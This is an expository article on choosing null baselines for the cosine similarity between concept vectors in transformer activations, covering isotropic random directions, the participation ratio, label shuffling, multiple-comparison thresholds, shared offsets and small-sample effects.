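# Random baselines for the cosine similarity between concept vectors

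## What a concept vector is and why its cosines need a baseline

A concept vector is a direction in a neural network's internal activity that researchers estimate from data and take to represent a concept, such as honesty, refusal, or the French language. Researchers usually measure how similar two concept vectors are by the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 0.15 means little by itself, so they compare it with what chance would produce, most often using a pair of random vectors. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two random vectors are almost always close to perpendicular, so even a small cosine is large by comparison. Whether that makes it remarkable depends on whether random vectors are the right baseline.

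### Activations and the residual stream

Most of this work concerns language models of the transformer type. Such a model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the current vectors and adds the result back to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. Write h₀ for a token's original vector. Each layer k makes two contributions: aₖ from its attention part, which moves information between tokens, and mₖ from its multilayer perceptron, which works on each token separately. After layer ℓ the residual stream at that token is

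h_ℓ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a_ℓ + m_ℓ).

The vector h_ℓ is called an activation vector, or activation, and the d-dimensional space that contains it is the activation space. According to Elhage and colleagues, d ranges from the hundreds in small models to the tens of thousands in large ones. For example, Gaperon, the Llama-type model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and d = 4,096.

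The individual coordinates of the residual stream are not special, because rotating the whole space, along with every weight matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore look for concepts in directions, which may involve all 4,096 coordinates. They assume that a concept corresponds to a direction, and that how far an activation extends along it measures how strongly the concept is present. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, in which every concept works this way, from a weak version, in which only some do. Comparing two concept vectors requires only the weak version, as long as both concepts are among those that work this way.

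### Two ways to estimate a direction

The simpler method is the difference of means. Researchers collect examples with the concept and examples without it, record one activation per example at a chosen layer, average each group, and subtract:

v = (mean activation with the concept) − (mean activation without it).

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) do this with paired examples in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. For honesty, they might ask a Llama 2 chat model whether the sky is often blue, once with "Yes" already appended as the answer and once with "No". They record the layer 13 activation at each answer token, subtract the "No" activation from the "Yes" activation, and average the differences over the training set. They then add a multiple of this average to the residual stream while the model generates text, to try to change its behaviour. A vector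 used this way is called a steering vector.

The other method is a linear probe, a classifier that predicts from an activation h whether the concept is present. It computes w·h + b, a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant, and converts the result into a prediction. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the prediction error on labelled examples. The weight vector w is the probe direction, and it is perpendicular to the boundary between "concept present" and "concept absent". Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the name "concept activation vector" for this kind of direction in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, where they used it on image classifiers.

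The two methods can disagree even on clean data. Suppose a layer has only two dimensions, and a model receives six requests. The three polite requests have activations (2, 0), (4, 2) and (6, 4), and the three blunt ones have activations (0, 0), (2, 2) and (4, 4). The polite mean is (4, 2) and the blunt mean is (2, 2), so the difference-of-means vector is (2, 0), which points along the first axis. But the first coordinate doesn't separate the groups, since 2 and 4 occur in both. The first coordinate minus the second does separate them, because it is 2 for every polite request and 0 for every blunt one. A linear probe that leaves the widest possible gap between the groups will therefore point along (1, −1). The two directions differ because the probe's direction also depends on how the examples vary around their group means, and it tilts away from directions in which both groups vary a lot.

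Both methods always return a vector. Kim and colleagues note that even a randomly chosen set of images will yield a concept activation vector. The difference of means will also yield a vector for any two groups of activations, because their averages will almost never be exactly equal. Having a vector labelled "honesty" is therefore no evidence that the model represents honesty, and a cosine between two such vectors can be computed even if the model represents neither concept.

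### Cosine similarity and what researchers infer from it

The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u·v) / (|u| |v|).

The cosine equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For the two politeness vectors above, the dot product of (2, 0) and (1, −1) is 2 and the lengths are 2 and √2, so the cosine is 1/√2, or about 0.71, which corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees. The cosine doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, which is useful because the length of a probe's weight vector depends on details of training. It does depend on which end of a concept each probe is trained to detect. Probes for "polite" and "blunt" trained on the same data have opposite directions, so researchers either align the signs beforehand or report the absolute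 value of the cosine.

Researchers often use the cosine between two concept vectors to check whether two procedures have found the same direction. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five ways of estimating one behaviour's direction, and treats a cosine near 1 as agreement up to scale and a value well below 1 as a different direction. Others use the cosine to test stability. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) varies the wording of the prompts from which he builds a direction and checks whether the direction stays the same. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compares a steering direction with its counterparts at other layers to see whether it stays the same throughout the model.

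The more ambitious inferences are about what a model's representations of two concepts, or of two kinds of data, have in common. If a probe for false statements about geography and a probe for false statements about ethics have a high cosine, one might infer that the model has a single representation of falsehood, and if the cosine is near zero, that it has two. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) reject both inferences in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. A low cosine may only mean that training failed to find a direction the two domains share, and a high cosine doesn't rule out further directions that serve only one domain. These objections hold however precisely the cosine is measured. But before drawing either inference, one also has to decide what counts as a high cosine.

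### Is 0.15 large?

Suppose a researcher extracts an honesty vector and a politeness vector from a layer with 4,096 dimensions and finds a cosine of 0.15. This looks negligible on a scale from 0 to 1, and the corresponding angle of about 81 degrees is not far from perpendicular. Deciding whether 0.15 is large requires a baseline for comparison.

Answering the question requires knowing what the cosine would have been if nothing interesting were going on. A null hypothesis is a precise statement of "nothing interesting", and the null distribution is the spread of values the cosine would take if that statement were true. Sometimes a formula gives this distribution. Otherwise, researchers simulate it by generating many cases in which the null hypothesis holds by construction and recording the cosine in each.

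Two numbers then summarize where 0.15 falls. The z-score is its distance from the centre of the null distribution, in standard deviations:

z = (observed cosine − mean of the null) / (standard deviation of the null).

When the null has mean zero, this reduces to the cosine divided by the standard deviation, which is the form used in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026). The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a cosine at least as extreme as the observed one, not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A small p-value shows that the data fit badly with one null hypothesis, but another uninteresting explanation may still fit them well.

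Under the null hypothesis that the two vectors are unrelated and equally likely to point in any direction, the standard deviation of their cosine is 1/√d, here 1/64 or about 0.0156. The measured cosine of 0.15 then has a z-score of 0.15/0.0156, or 9.6, and a p-value below one in a billion trillion. If the researcher had instead shuffled the labels "honest" and "dishonest" among the examples and refitted the vector many times, its cosines with the politeness vector might have centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.10 (a figure invented for illustration). Against this null distribution, the same 0.15 would have a z-score of only 1.5 and, if the distribution is roughly bell-shaped, a p-value of about 0.13, too high to report as a discovery.

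Even a cosine that no null can explain does not show that two directions do the same thing in the model. To test for that, researchers must intervene on each direction and compare the effects, because a direction can carry information that later layers never use, as Barez and colleagues stress about probes.

### What "chance" randomizes

Whether a cosine of 0.15 is above chance depends on what one randomizes to define chance, and researchers who study concept vectors randomize at least three different things.

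Ecologists also have to decide whether a pattern is surprising, and they use null models to do it. Animals that often associate, for example, may only live in the same place. *A guide to null models for animal social network analysis* recommends randomizing the aspect of interest, such as who appears with whom, and holding everything else as constant as possible, including where the observers saw each animal. The null model should be one that "actually represents the biological null hypothesis being tested", as *Constructing, conducting and interpreting animal social network analysis* puts it.

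The crudest baseline for concept vectors replaces one or both of them with vectors in random directions. This tests the hypothesis that the extracted vectors point in arbitrary directions. It holds almost nothing constant, because it removes the influence of the texts, the model's typical activations at that layer and the extraction method along with that of the concept.

Randomizing the labels keeps more of the original procedure. The researcher uses the same texts, activations and method, but shuffles which examples count as having the concept. This tests the hypothesis that the labels have nothing to do with the activations. Finally, the researcher can keep real labels but randomize the choice of concepts, replacing honesty with an unrelated or nonsense concept and extracting its vector in the usual way. This tests the hypothesis that honesty and politeness are no more alike than any two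 concepts. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) compares steering scores with "shuffled or pseudo-concept nulls", which can randomize either the labels or the concept.

Different baselines can lead to different conclusions about the same cosine. Suppose the honest answers in the data happen to be longer than the dishonest ones, and the polite requests longer than the blunt ones. Both vectors will then point partly toward "long text", and suppose that this alone produces the cosine of 0.15. Comparing it with the cosines of arbitrary directions would not reveal the problem, because those directions have no link to text length and 0.15 would be far outside their distribution. Shuffling the labels may not reveal it either, because that breaks the link between label and length along with the link between label and honesty. A set of vectors for unrelated concepts whose positive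 examples are also longer would reveal it. Their cosines with the politeness vector would also be around 0.15, and the researcher would see that honesty had nothing to do with the result.

The first two tests are still valid, since each rejects the hypothesis it was designed to reject. But it is a mistake to treat either rejection as evidence that honesty and politeness share a representation, because neither test rules out more mundane explanations.

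### Covariance and the participation ratio

There is a further choice hidden inside "draw a random direction". One can draw so that every direction is equally likely, or so that the directions in which real activations vary most turn up most often. The latter requires a description of how activations vary, and the standard description is the covariance matrix. Take n activations h₁, …, hₙ with mean h̄. Their covariance matrix is

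Σ = (1/n) Σᵢ (hᵢ − h̄)(hᵢ − h̄)ᵀ,

where Σᵢ means a sum over the examples. It is a d-by-d table. The entries on its diagonal are the variances of the single coordinates, and each entry off the diagonal records how two coordinates vary together: positive if they tend to rise and fall in step, negative if one tends to rise as the other falls.

Any covariance matrix has a set of d mutually perpendicular axes, and the covariance of the data between any two of them is zero. The variance along each axis is an eigenvalue of the matrix, written λ. The three blunt requests from the earlier example, (0, 0), (2, 2) and (4, 4), lie on one diagonal line. Their covariance matrix has eigenvalues of 16/3 along the diagonal and 0 across it. These activations vary in only one dimension, although the layer has two.

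The participation ratio (PR) turns this observation into a number:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_d²).

With three eigenvalues of 1, 1 and 1, the participation ratio is 3²/3 = 3, so all three dimensions count in full. With eigenvalues of 8, 1 and 1, it is 10²/66, or about 1.5, because one axis holds four fifths of the variance. With 10, 0 and 0, it is 1. In general, the ratio ranges from 1, when all the variance lies along a single axis, to d, when every axis has the same variance. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, describe it as a soft count of the nonzero eigenvalues. For example, eigenvalues of 5, 5 and 0 give a ratio of 2. Raising the last one to 0.1 increases the ratio only to 2.04, although a strict count would rise from 2 to 3.

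The participation ratio depends on how many examples went into the covariance matrix. Because n activations vary around their own mean in at most n − 1 directions, a small sample can make a layer look narrower than it is. The ratio also ignores the mean, which the covariance subtracts. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) makes the same point about embeddings, noting that after centring, the ratio measures the shape of the spread and leaves out the direction that all the vectors share. Researchers call activations anisotropic when they are uneven across directions, which can result from a nonzero mean, unequal variances, or both. The participation ratio reflects only the unequal variances, so a layer whose activations had a large mean but equal variance in every direction would have a participation ratio of d.

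## The cosine between two uniformly random directions

The isotropic null is the distribution of the cosine between two directions drawn uniformly from the sphere, so that all directions are equally likely. Its standard deviation is 1/√d, which earlier gave a z-score of 9.6 for a cosine of 0.15. The distribution has an exact formula that takes a few steps to derive.

### Reducing two vectors to one coordinate

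The cosine doesn't depend on length, so we can scale both vectors to length 1, which makes them points u and x on the unit sphere in d dimensions. Let u be fixed and let x be uniformly random. Rotating the whole space doesn't change the cosine, because both vectors turn together. It doesn't change the distribution of x either, because a uniform distribution is the same in every direction. We can therefore rotate the space until u = (1, 0, …, 0). Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, call this choosing a "north pole". The cosine is now u·x = x₁, the first coordinate of x.

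The mean of x₁ is 0, because x and −x are equally likely. For the variance, use the fact that x has length 1:

x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d² = 1.

All axes are equivalent, so the squared coordinates x₁², …, x_d² have the same average. These d averages add up to 1, so each is 1/d. Since x₁ has mean 0, its variance is the average of x₁², which is 1/d, and its standard deviation is 1/√d.

The usual method of simulating x gives the same result. It draws d independent numbers g₁, …, g_d from the standard normal distribution and divides the vector g by its length. The direction of g is uniform because the probability density of g depends only on its length. (Drawing each coordinate uniformly between −1 and 1 would instead produce too many directions pointing toward the corners of a cube, as Bandeira and colleagues explain.) In high dimensions, the length of g is close to √d. In *Lecture Notes on High-Dimensional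 Data*, Wegner (2021) drew 50,000 such vectors in 100 dimensions, and their lengths clustered around 10. The cosine x₁ = g₁/|g| is therefore roughly a standard normal number divided by √d.

### The exact distribution

The variance gives the typical size of a chance cosine, but a p-value requires the whole distribution. *SQ Lower Bounds for Random Sparse Planted Vector Problem* (2023) derives it by cutting the sphere into thin belts, like the bands between lines of latitude on a globe. The points at height x₁ = z form a smaller sphere with radius √(1−z²), whose size is proportional to that radius raised to the power d−2. The belt between z and z + dz is slanted, so its width is dz/√(1−z²), which is more than dz. Multiplying size by width gives an area proportional to (1−z²)^((d−3)/2) dz. Scaling this so that the total probability is 1 gives the density of the cosine:

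f(z) = Γ(d/2) / (√π Γ((d−1)/2)) · (1−z²)^((d−3)/2), for z between −1 and 1.

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions.

In three dimensions the exponent is 0 and the density is flat, so a cosine near 0.9 is as likely as one near 0.1. In 4,096 dimensions the exponent is 2,046.5, and the density falls quickly as z moves away from 0, reaching 0.6 percent of its peak at z = 0.05. If u is the north pole, 99 percent of the sphere's surface lies within 2.3 degrees of the equator, the set of points perpendicular to u.

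Mathematicians call this behaviour concentration of measure. A quantity that depends smoothly on many independent inputs, and not too much on any one of them, hardly varies. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, prove that the probability of an angle at least ε away from 90 degrees is at most K√d (cos ε)^(d−2), where K is a constant that does not depend on the dimension d. For any fixed ε, this bound shrinks exponentially as d grows, which makes precise the common remark that random vectors in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal.

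Any standard statistics package can compute tail probabilities for z after a change of variable. Thordsen and Schubert (2020) show in *ABID* that (1 + z)/2 follows a Beta distribution, a standard family on the interval from 0 to 1, with both parameters equal to (d−1)/2. Equivalently, z² follows a Beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (d−1)/2, and *High-Probability Guarantees for Random Zeroth-Order Gradient Descent on Smooth Functions* (2026) gives a short proof. *Memory vectors for similarity search in high-dimensional spaces* (2014) uses another form, in which (d−1)z²/(1−z²) has an F distribution with 1 and d−1 degrees of freedom.

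The normal approximation is usually good enough. For small z, the logarithm of 1−z² is close to −z², so the density is roughly proportional to exp(−dz²/2), a normal curve with mean 0 and variance 1/d. Cai and colleagues plotted the corresponding density for angles and found it very close to normal from five dimensions upward.

### The numbers for real model sizes

For three common dimensions, the table lists the standard deviation of the cosine, three times that value ("3-sigma"), and the angle whose cosine is 3-sigma. About 99.7 percent of random pairs have a cosine within 3-sigma of zero.

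| Dimension d | Standard deviation, 1/√d | 3-sigma threshold, 3/√d | Angle at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.0361 | 0.108 | 83.8° |
| 4,096 | 0.0156 | 0.047 | 87.3° |
| 5,120 | 0.0140 | 0.042 | 87.6° |

*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses the 768-dimensional threshold as a reference line. *Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) reports a simulated 99.9 percent band of ±0.036 for random pairs in 8,129 dimensions, which matches the formula's value of 3.29/√8,129 ≈ 0.036.

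At d = 4,096, a cosine of 0.05 is 3.2 standard deviations from 0. The exact probability of a cosine of 0.05 or more is 0.00068, and the probability of one at least that far from 0, positive or negative, is 0.0014, or about one pair in 730. The normal approximation gives almost the same figures. For a cosine of 0.15, the exact two-sided probability is about 5 × 10⁻²², while the normal approximation gives 8 × 10⁻²². The relative error is large, but both probabilities are so small that the difference would not change any conclusion.

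The standard deviation alone does not justify such tiny probabilities. *Vision Hopfield Memory Networks for Image Recognition* (2026) derives the variance of 1/d from a much weaker assumption than uniformity, namely that swapping coordinates or flipping their signs leaves the distribution unchanged. Vectors that each point along one of the 4,096 coordinate axes, with the axis and sign chosen at random, also satisfy this assumption. Two such vectors are perpendicular unless they land on the same axis, in which case their cosine is 1 or −1. The variance is still 1/4,096, but a cosine beyond ±0.15 has probability 1/4,096, or 0.00024, about 5 × 10¹⁷ times the probability for uniform directions.

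### One-sided and two-sided tests

A one-sided test counts only cosines at least as large as the observed one, and a two-sided test also counts those at least as far below 0. A one-sided test is right when the researcher predicted the sign before looking and would have treated a large cosine of the opposite sign as a failure. For example, someone who extracts an honesty vector from each of two datasets, with "honest" as the positive class in both, expects a positive cosine, so a cosine of −0.15 would count against that expectation.

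The test should be two-sided if the researcher did not predict the sign of the cosine in advance. The definitions of honesty and politeness, for example, do not determine whether their vectors should have a positive or a negative cosine, and most researchers would report a result of either sign. Choosing the side after seeing the sign doubles the rate of false alarms. A two-sided test is also right when the sign of a vector is arbitrary or the researcher reports the absolute value of the cosine. At d = 4,096, the 5 percent threshold is 0.026 for a one-sided test and 0.031 for a two-sided one.

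Absolute values also need care because their average under the isotropic null is about 0.8/√d, not 0. At d = 4,096 this is 0.012, so chance alone would produce a table of absolute cosines with that average.

### Reporting the largest of many cosines

These probabilities apply to a single comparison that the researcher chose in advance. Suppose instead that a researcher extracts vectors for 1,000 concepts and reports the most similar pair. There are 499,500 pairs, and about 340 of those pairs would have a cosine above 0.05 even if all the vectors were uniformly random.

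How large would the largest cosine be? The number of pairs among n vectors is about n²/2, and the probability that one pair's cosine exceeds t is, roughly, exp(−dt²/2). Multiplying the two gives the expected number of pairs above t. It falls to about 1 when dt²/2 is close to 2 ln n, where ln is the natural logarithm, and solving for t gives

largest cosine ≈ √(4 ln n / d).

Cai and colleagues prove a sharper version. If θ is the smallest angle among the n vectors, then d cos²θ equals 4 ln n − ln ln n plus a random term that stays bounded in size as n and d grow, provided ln n does not grow faster than √d. The proof has to account for overlap between the pairs. Any two cosines are independent, even if they share a vector, but the whole collection is not.

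For 1,000 vectors at d = 4,096, ln n is 6.91 and the simple formula gives √(27.6/4,096), or 0.082. Including the ln ln n term lowers this to 0.079. Based on the exact tail probability, the largest cosine has a 50 percent chance of exceeding 0.073 and a 5 percent chance of exceeding 0.081. A researcher who searches all pairs should therefore use a threshold of about 0.08, well above the 0.047 in the table.

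Comparing one vector with m others is a smaller search, and the formula becomes √(2 ln m / d), which is 0.058 for m = 1,000. This estimate is again slightly high, since the best match among 1,000 random vectors has about an even chance of exceeding 0.05. A cosine of 0.05 therefore has a p-value of 0.0007 in one planned comparison but is an ordinary result for the best of a thousand.

The threshold rises slowly with the number of vectors searched. At d = 4,096, going from a thousand vectors to a million raises it only from 0.082 to 0.116, and a search would need about 76 billion uniformly random vectors to have an even chance of finding a pair with a cosine of 0.15. Searching can therefore explain a cosine of 0.05 in this dimension but not one of 0.15. In low dimensions, a search can find much larger cosines by chance. Cai and colleagues calculate that a cosine as large as 0.615 can arise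 among 50 random vectors in 30 dimensions.

Choosing the best layer also makes a large cosine more likely to arise by chance. Suppose a researcher computes the cosine between two concept vectors at each of a model's 32 layers and reports the largest. The probability that at least one of the 32 exceeds a given value is at most 32 times the probability for one layer. For a cosine of 0.05 and a one-sided test, this bound is 32 × 0.00068, or 0.022. Keeping the false alarm rate to at most 5 percent means raising the threshold from 0.026 to 0.046. This correction is valid however the layers depend on one another, but it may be stricter than necessary. Each layer only adds to the residual stream it receives, so neighbouring layers often yield similar vectors, and the 32 layers are then equivalent to fewer than 32 independent attempts.

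Other choices multiply the number of attempts. Trying five token positions and two extraction methods at every layer takes 320 attempts, which raises the bound for a cosine of 0.05 to 0.22. The researcher can avoid the correction by fixing all these choices before computing any cosines.

### What rejecting this null establishes

The derivation did not restrict u, so the distribution of the cosine is the same whether u is an honesty vector, a coordinate axis or another random vector. *Asymptotic Optimality of the High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism* (2026) states the formula for a fixed vector and a single random one. The isotropic null therefore assumes only that at least one of the two directions is uniform on the sphere and independent of the other, and nothing about concepts, labels or activations.

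A cosine of 0.15 at d = 4,096 is extremely strong evidence against the hypothesis that two directions are uniformly random, but that hypothesis was never credible for fitted vectors. A difference-of-means vector is a weighted sum of activations, so it inherits their geometry, including any part due to chance variation among the examples. A probe direction depends on the same activations through training. There is no reason to expect either method to produce all directions equally often, even when the labels are meaningless.

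In an extreme case, a layer might have 4,096 dimensions but activations that all lie in a 100-dimensional subspace. Every difference-of-means vector would then lie in that subspace too. If two such vectors were unrelated and uniformly random within it, their cosine would have a standard deviation of 1/√100, or 0.1, and its absolute value would be at least 0.15 about 13 percent of the time. Under the isotropic null for the full space, a cosine of 0.15 would still have a z-score of 9.6. The null would be rejected because the layer uses few of its dimensions, which has no bearing on whether honesty and politeness are related.

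Thordsen and Schubert use this relationship in reverse, estimating the number of dimensions that data occupy as 1 divided by the average squared cosine. They also prove that for any collection of vectors in d dimensions, the average squared cosine over all pairs, counting each vector paired with itself, is at least 1/d. Uniformly random directions approach this minimum as the collection grows. So two directions drawn independently from any distribution have a typical chance cosine of at least 1/√d, which makes the isotropic null the lowest baseline of this kind.

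The uniform baseline is still the right one for some of the random control vectors that researchers use to test steering vectors. *SteerCheck* (2026) generates one set of controls by drawing vectors from a normal distribution and dividing them by their length, and describes the result as a null that "preserves nothing but scale". The cosine between such a control and any steering vector follows the exact distribution, because the control is uniform and independent of the steering vector. At d = 4,096, a cosine of 0.15 between the two would almost certainly mean a bug in the code.

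The isotropic null is also close to correct for differences of means after whitening, a linear change of coordinates that gives the activations equal variance in every direction. If the labels are unrelated to the activations, the difference between two large group averages is then nearly normal noise with equal variance in every direction, so its direction is nearly uniform. The approximation requires separate examples for the two concept vectors and enough data to estimate the covariance matrix well, which has about 8.4 million distinct entries at d = 4,096.

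## How uneven variance, few examples and shared controls raise the chance cosine

Concept vectors are computed from activations, so a realistic null hypothesis keeps the activations and makes only the labels meaningless. Under this null, the cosine of 0.15 between the honesty and politeness vectors at d = 4,096 may be unremarkable, or even lower than expected. This depends on how unevenly the activations vary, whether the two vectors share examples or a control group, and the method used to compute the vectors. Results without a named source follow from the algebra shown with them.

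Consider a difference-of-means vector first. Suppose a researcher labels n₊ activations "honest" and n₋ others "dishonest" at random, and that all of them are independent draws from a population with mean μ and covariance Σ. Each group mean is then μ plus noise, and the noise has covariance Σ/n₊ in one group and Σ/n₋ in the other. Subtracting the means removes μ and leaves a vector with expected value zero and covariance

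(1/n₊ + 1/n₋) Σ.

Averages over many examples are approximately normal, so this vector behaves like a constant times a draw from N(0, Σ), the normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ. The constant does not affect the cosine. Collecting more examples therefore makes the chance difference shorter but does not change which directions it tends to point in.

### Uneven variance

Let x and y be two independent draws from N(0, Σ). They stand for an honesty vector and a politeness vector fitted to meaningless labels on separate examples. Along the axes of Σ, where the variances are the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d, the coordinates are xᵢ = √λᵢ zᵢ and yᵢ = √λᵢ wᵢ, with every zᵢ and wᵢ an independent standard normal number. The dot product is

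x·y = λ₁z₁w₁ + λ₂z₂w₂ + … + λ_d z_d w_d.

Each term has mean 0 and variance λᵢ², so the dot product has variance λ₁² + … + λ_d². The squared lengths of x and y both average λ₁ + … + λ_d. Dividing the one by the square of the other gives

E[cos²] ≈ (λ₁² + … + λ_d²) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² = tr(Σ²) / (tr Σ)² = 1/PR.

Here E is the average over random draws, and tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues. *Trainability Beyond Linearity in Variational Quantum Objectives* (2026), a quantum computing paper, gives this derivation and recommends using the ratio in place of the number of dimensions when directions are not uniform. Since the cosine has mean 0, its standard deviation is about 1/√PR, compared with 1/√d under the isotropic null.

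Suppose the layer with 4,096 dimensions has a participation ratio of 40. The chance cosine then has a standard deviation of 1/√40, or 0.158, and the observed cosine of 0.15 has a z-score of 0.95, down from 9.6.

A layer can have a low participation ratio even if every axis carries some variance. One of the spectra that the quantum computing paper considers is a power law, in which the variance of axis i is proportional to 1 divided by a power of i. For d = 4,096, the formula gives these values:

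| Variance of axis i | Participation ratio | Chance spread, 1/√PR | z-score of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for all i | 4,096 | 0.016 | 9.6 |
| Proportional to 1/√i | 1,800 | 0.024 | 6.4 |
| Proportional to 1/i | 48 | 0.144 | 1.0 |

If the variance falls faster than 1/i, the participation ratio approaches a fixed number as d grows. A wider model with the same kind of spectrum would then have almost the same chance cosine, although the isotropic null would predict a smaller one.

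The formula is an approximation because it replaces the squared length of each vector with the average squared length. The standard deviation of the squared length is √(2/PR) times its mean, where PR is the participation ratio. This is 22 percent of the mean at a participation ratio of 40, but 100 percent at a ratio of 2, where the replacement makes no sense.

Dürre, Tyler and Vogel (2015) supply what an exact answer needs in *On the eigenvalues of the spatial sign covariance matrix*. Scale each draw from N(0, Σ) to length 1, and let δᵢ be the average of its squared coordinate along axis i. The δᵢ add up to 1, and for two independent draws

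E[cos²] = δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²

holds exactly. Dürre and his coauthors express each δᵢ as a one-dimensional integral, which they could compute without difficulty in 10,000 dimensions, so a layer of 4,096 poses no problem. They also prove that the δᵢ are closer together than the eigenvalues of Σ. It follows that the exact average of cos² is never more than 1/PR, so the simple formula errs on the side of making an observed cosine look too ordinary.

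The error can be large. If one axis holds half the variance and the other 4,095 share the rest equally, the participation ratio is 4.0 and the formula gives a spread of 0.50, while the exact value is 0.34. *Covariance-Aware Scoring* (Tamang, Forouzandeh and colleagues, 2026) reports even lower ratios, from 2.4 to 3.1, for 512-dimensional image features from the CLIP model.

The spread of chance cosines depends somewhat on the spectrum, even when the participation ratio is fixed at 40. If 40 axes have equal variance and the rest have none, the spread is exactly 0.158. But the ratio is also 40 if a single axis has 766 times the variance of each of the others. The exact spread is then 0.129, which raises the z-score of a cosine of 0.15 to 1.2. The probability of a cosine at least this far from 0 is about 0.35 for the 40 equal axes and 0.21 for the single dominant one, which is too high in both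 cases for a researcher to report a discovery.

So far both vectors have had the same covariance, but honesty and politeness examples may come from different kinds of text. For directions with covariances Σ₁ and Σ₂, the quantum computing paper gives

E[cos²] ≈ tr(Σ₁Σ₂) / (tr Σ₁ · tr Σ₂).

If each dataset varies equally along 40 axes and they share 20 of them, the mean squared cosine is 20/1,600, and the spread falls from 0.158 to 0.112. If they share no axes, the chance cosine is zero. A participation ratio computed on pooled data can therefore make the chance cosine look too large or too small, so it is better to use the covariance of the relevant texts at the same layer. Setting Σ₂ to the identity matrix gives the isotropic value of 1/d for any Σ₁.

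### A common offset

Uneven variance widens the distribution of the chance cosine but leaves its centre at 0. A nonzero mean moves the centre. Take two raw activations, x = μ + e and y = μ + f, where e and f are independent noise with mean zero and covariance Σ. The average of x·y is |μ|², since all the terms that contain noise average to zero. The squared length of each activation averages |μ|² + tr Σ, so

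E[cos] ≈ |μ|² / (|μ|² + tr Σ).

This expression does not contain d, so adding dimensions won't shrink it if |μ|² and the total variance grow in proportion. An offset with |μ|² equal to 18 percent of the total variance produces an average cosine of 0.15 between activations that have nothing else in common.

Averaging makes the problem worse. If the researcher uses the mean activation on 50 honest examples as the honesty vector, without subtracting anything, the noise term falls from tr Σ to tr Σ/50. With the same offset, the expected cosine between two such means rises from 0.15 to 0.90. Raw concept means should therefore have a high cosine whenever activations share an offset, whatever the concepts.

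Subtraction solves this because the two copies of μ cancel in the difference (μ + noise₊) − (μ + noise₋). *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* subtracts a common centre from image and text activations before comparing them, and points out that the steering vectors stay the same because each is already a difference between two means within one modality. The paper places the centre midway between the image mean and the text mean so that having more images than sentences would not pull it toward the images.

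An offset cancels only if both groups have it. Any other difference between the groups, such as text length in the earlier example, remains in the vector no matter how much data the researcher collects.

The offset can also return through the participation ratio if the researcher computes the ratio from the uncentred average of hhᵀ over activations h instead of the covariance. Tamang and colleagues show that, for data in several classes, the uncentred matrix is the sum of the variation within classes, the variation between classes, and the outer product of the overall mean with itself. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* reports that this mean direction dominates the uncentred spectrum of its text embeddings.

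Using the uncentred participation ratio can greatly inflate the baseline. Suppose the centred ratio is 40, |μ|² equals the total variance, and μ is perpendicular to the main axes of variation. The uncentred ratio is then only 3.9, and the formula gives a chance spread of 0.51 instead of the correct 0.158. A researcher who uses the uncentred ratio will dismiss cosines of 0.4 or 0.5 that chance would rarely produce.

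### Few examples

The spread of 1/√PR applies when the two vectors come from separate examples. Researchers often label one dataset for several concepts, and then the spread also depends on the number of examples.

Suppose the researcher takes the difference within each of n pairs of activations, which gives the vectors g₁, …, gₙ. If the honesty labels are meaningless, the member of each pair labelled honest is effectively chosen at random. The honesty vector is then proportional to s₁g₁ + … + sₙgₙ, where each sign sᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The politeness vector uses the same differences with its own independent signs tᵢ.

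The simplest case has differences that are all equally long and perpendicular to one another. The cosine is then

cos = (s₁t₁ + s₂t₂ + … + sₙtₙ) / n.

Each product is +1 if the two labels agree on that pair and −1 if they disagree. The average of n such random signs has a standard deviation of 1/√n, whatever d is. With 50 pairs this is 0.141, so the cosine of 0.15 has a z-score of 1.06. For example, if the labels agree on 29 pairs and disagree on 21, the cosine is 0.16. A split at least this uneven occurs by chance 32 percent of the time.

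No set of differences can bring the spread below 1/√n. Both vectors lie in the subspace that the n differences span, which has at most n dimensions. A unit vector in that subspace has at most n coordinates, and their average squares add up to 1. E[cos²] is the sum of the squares of those averages, so it reaches its minimum of 1/n when they all equal 1/n. A layer with a million dimensions would have the same minimum spread as one with 4,096. For unpaired data with a balanced random split of n examples, the minimum is 1/√(n−1), because subtracting one group's mean from the other's removes one more dimension.

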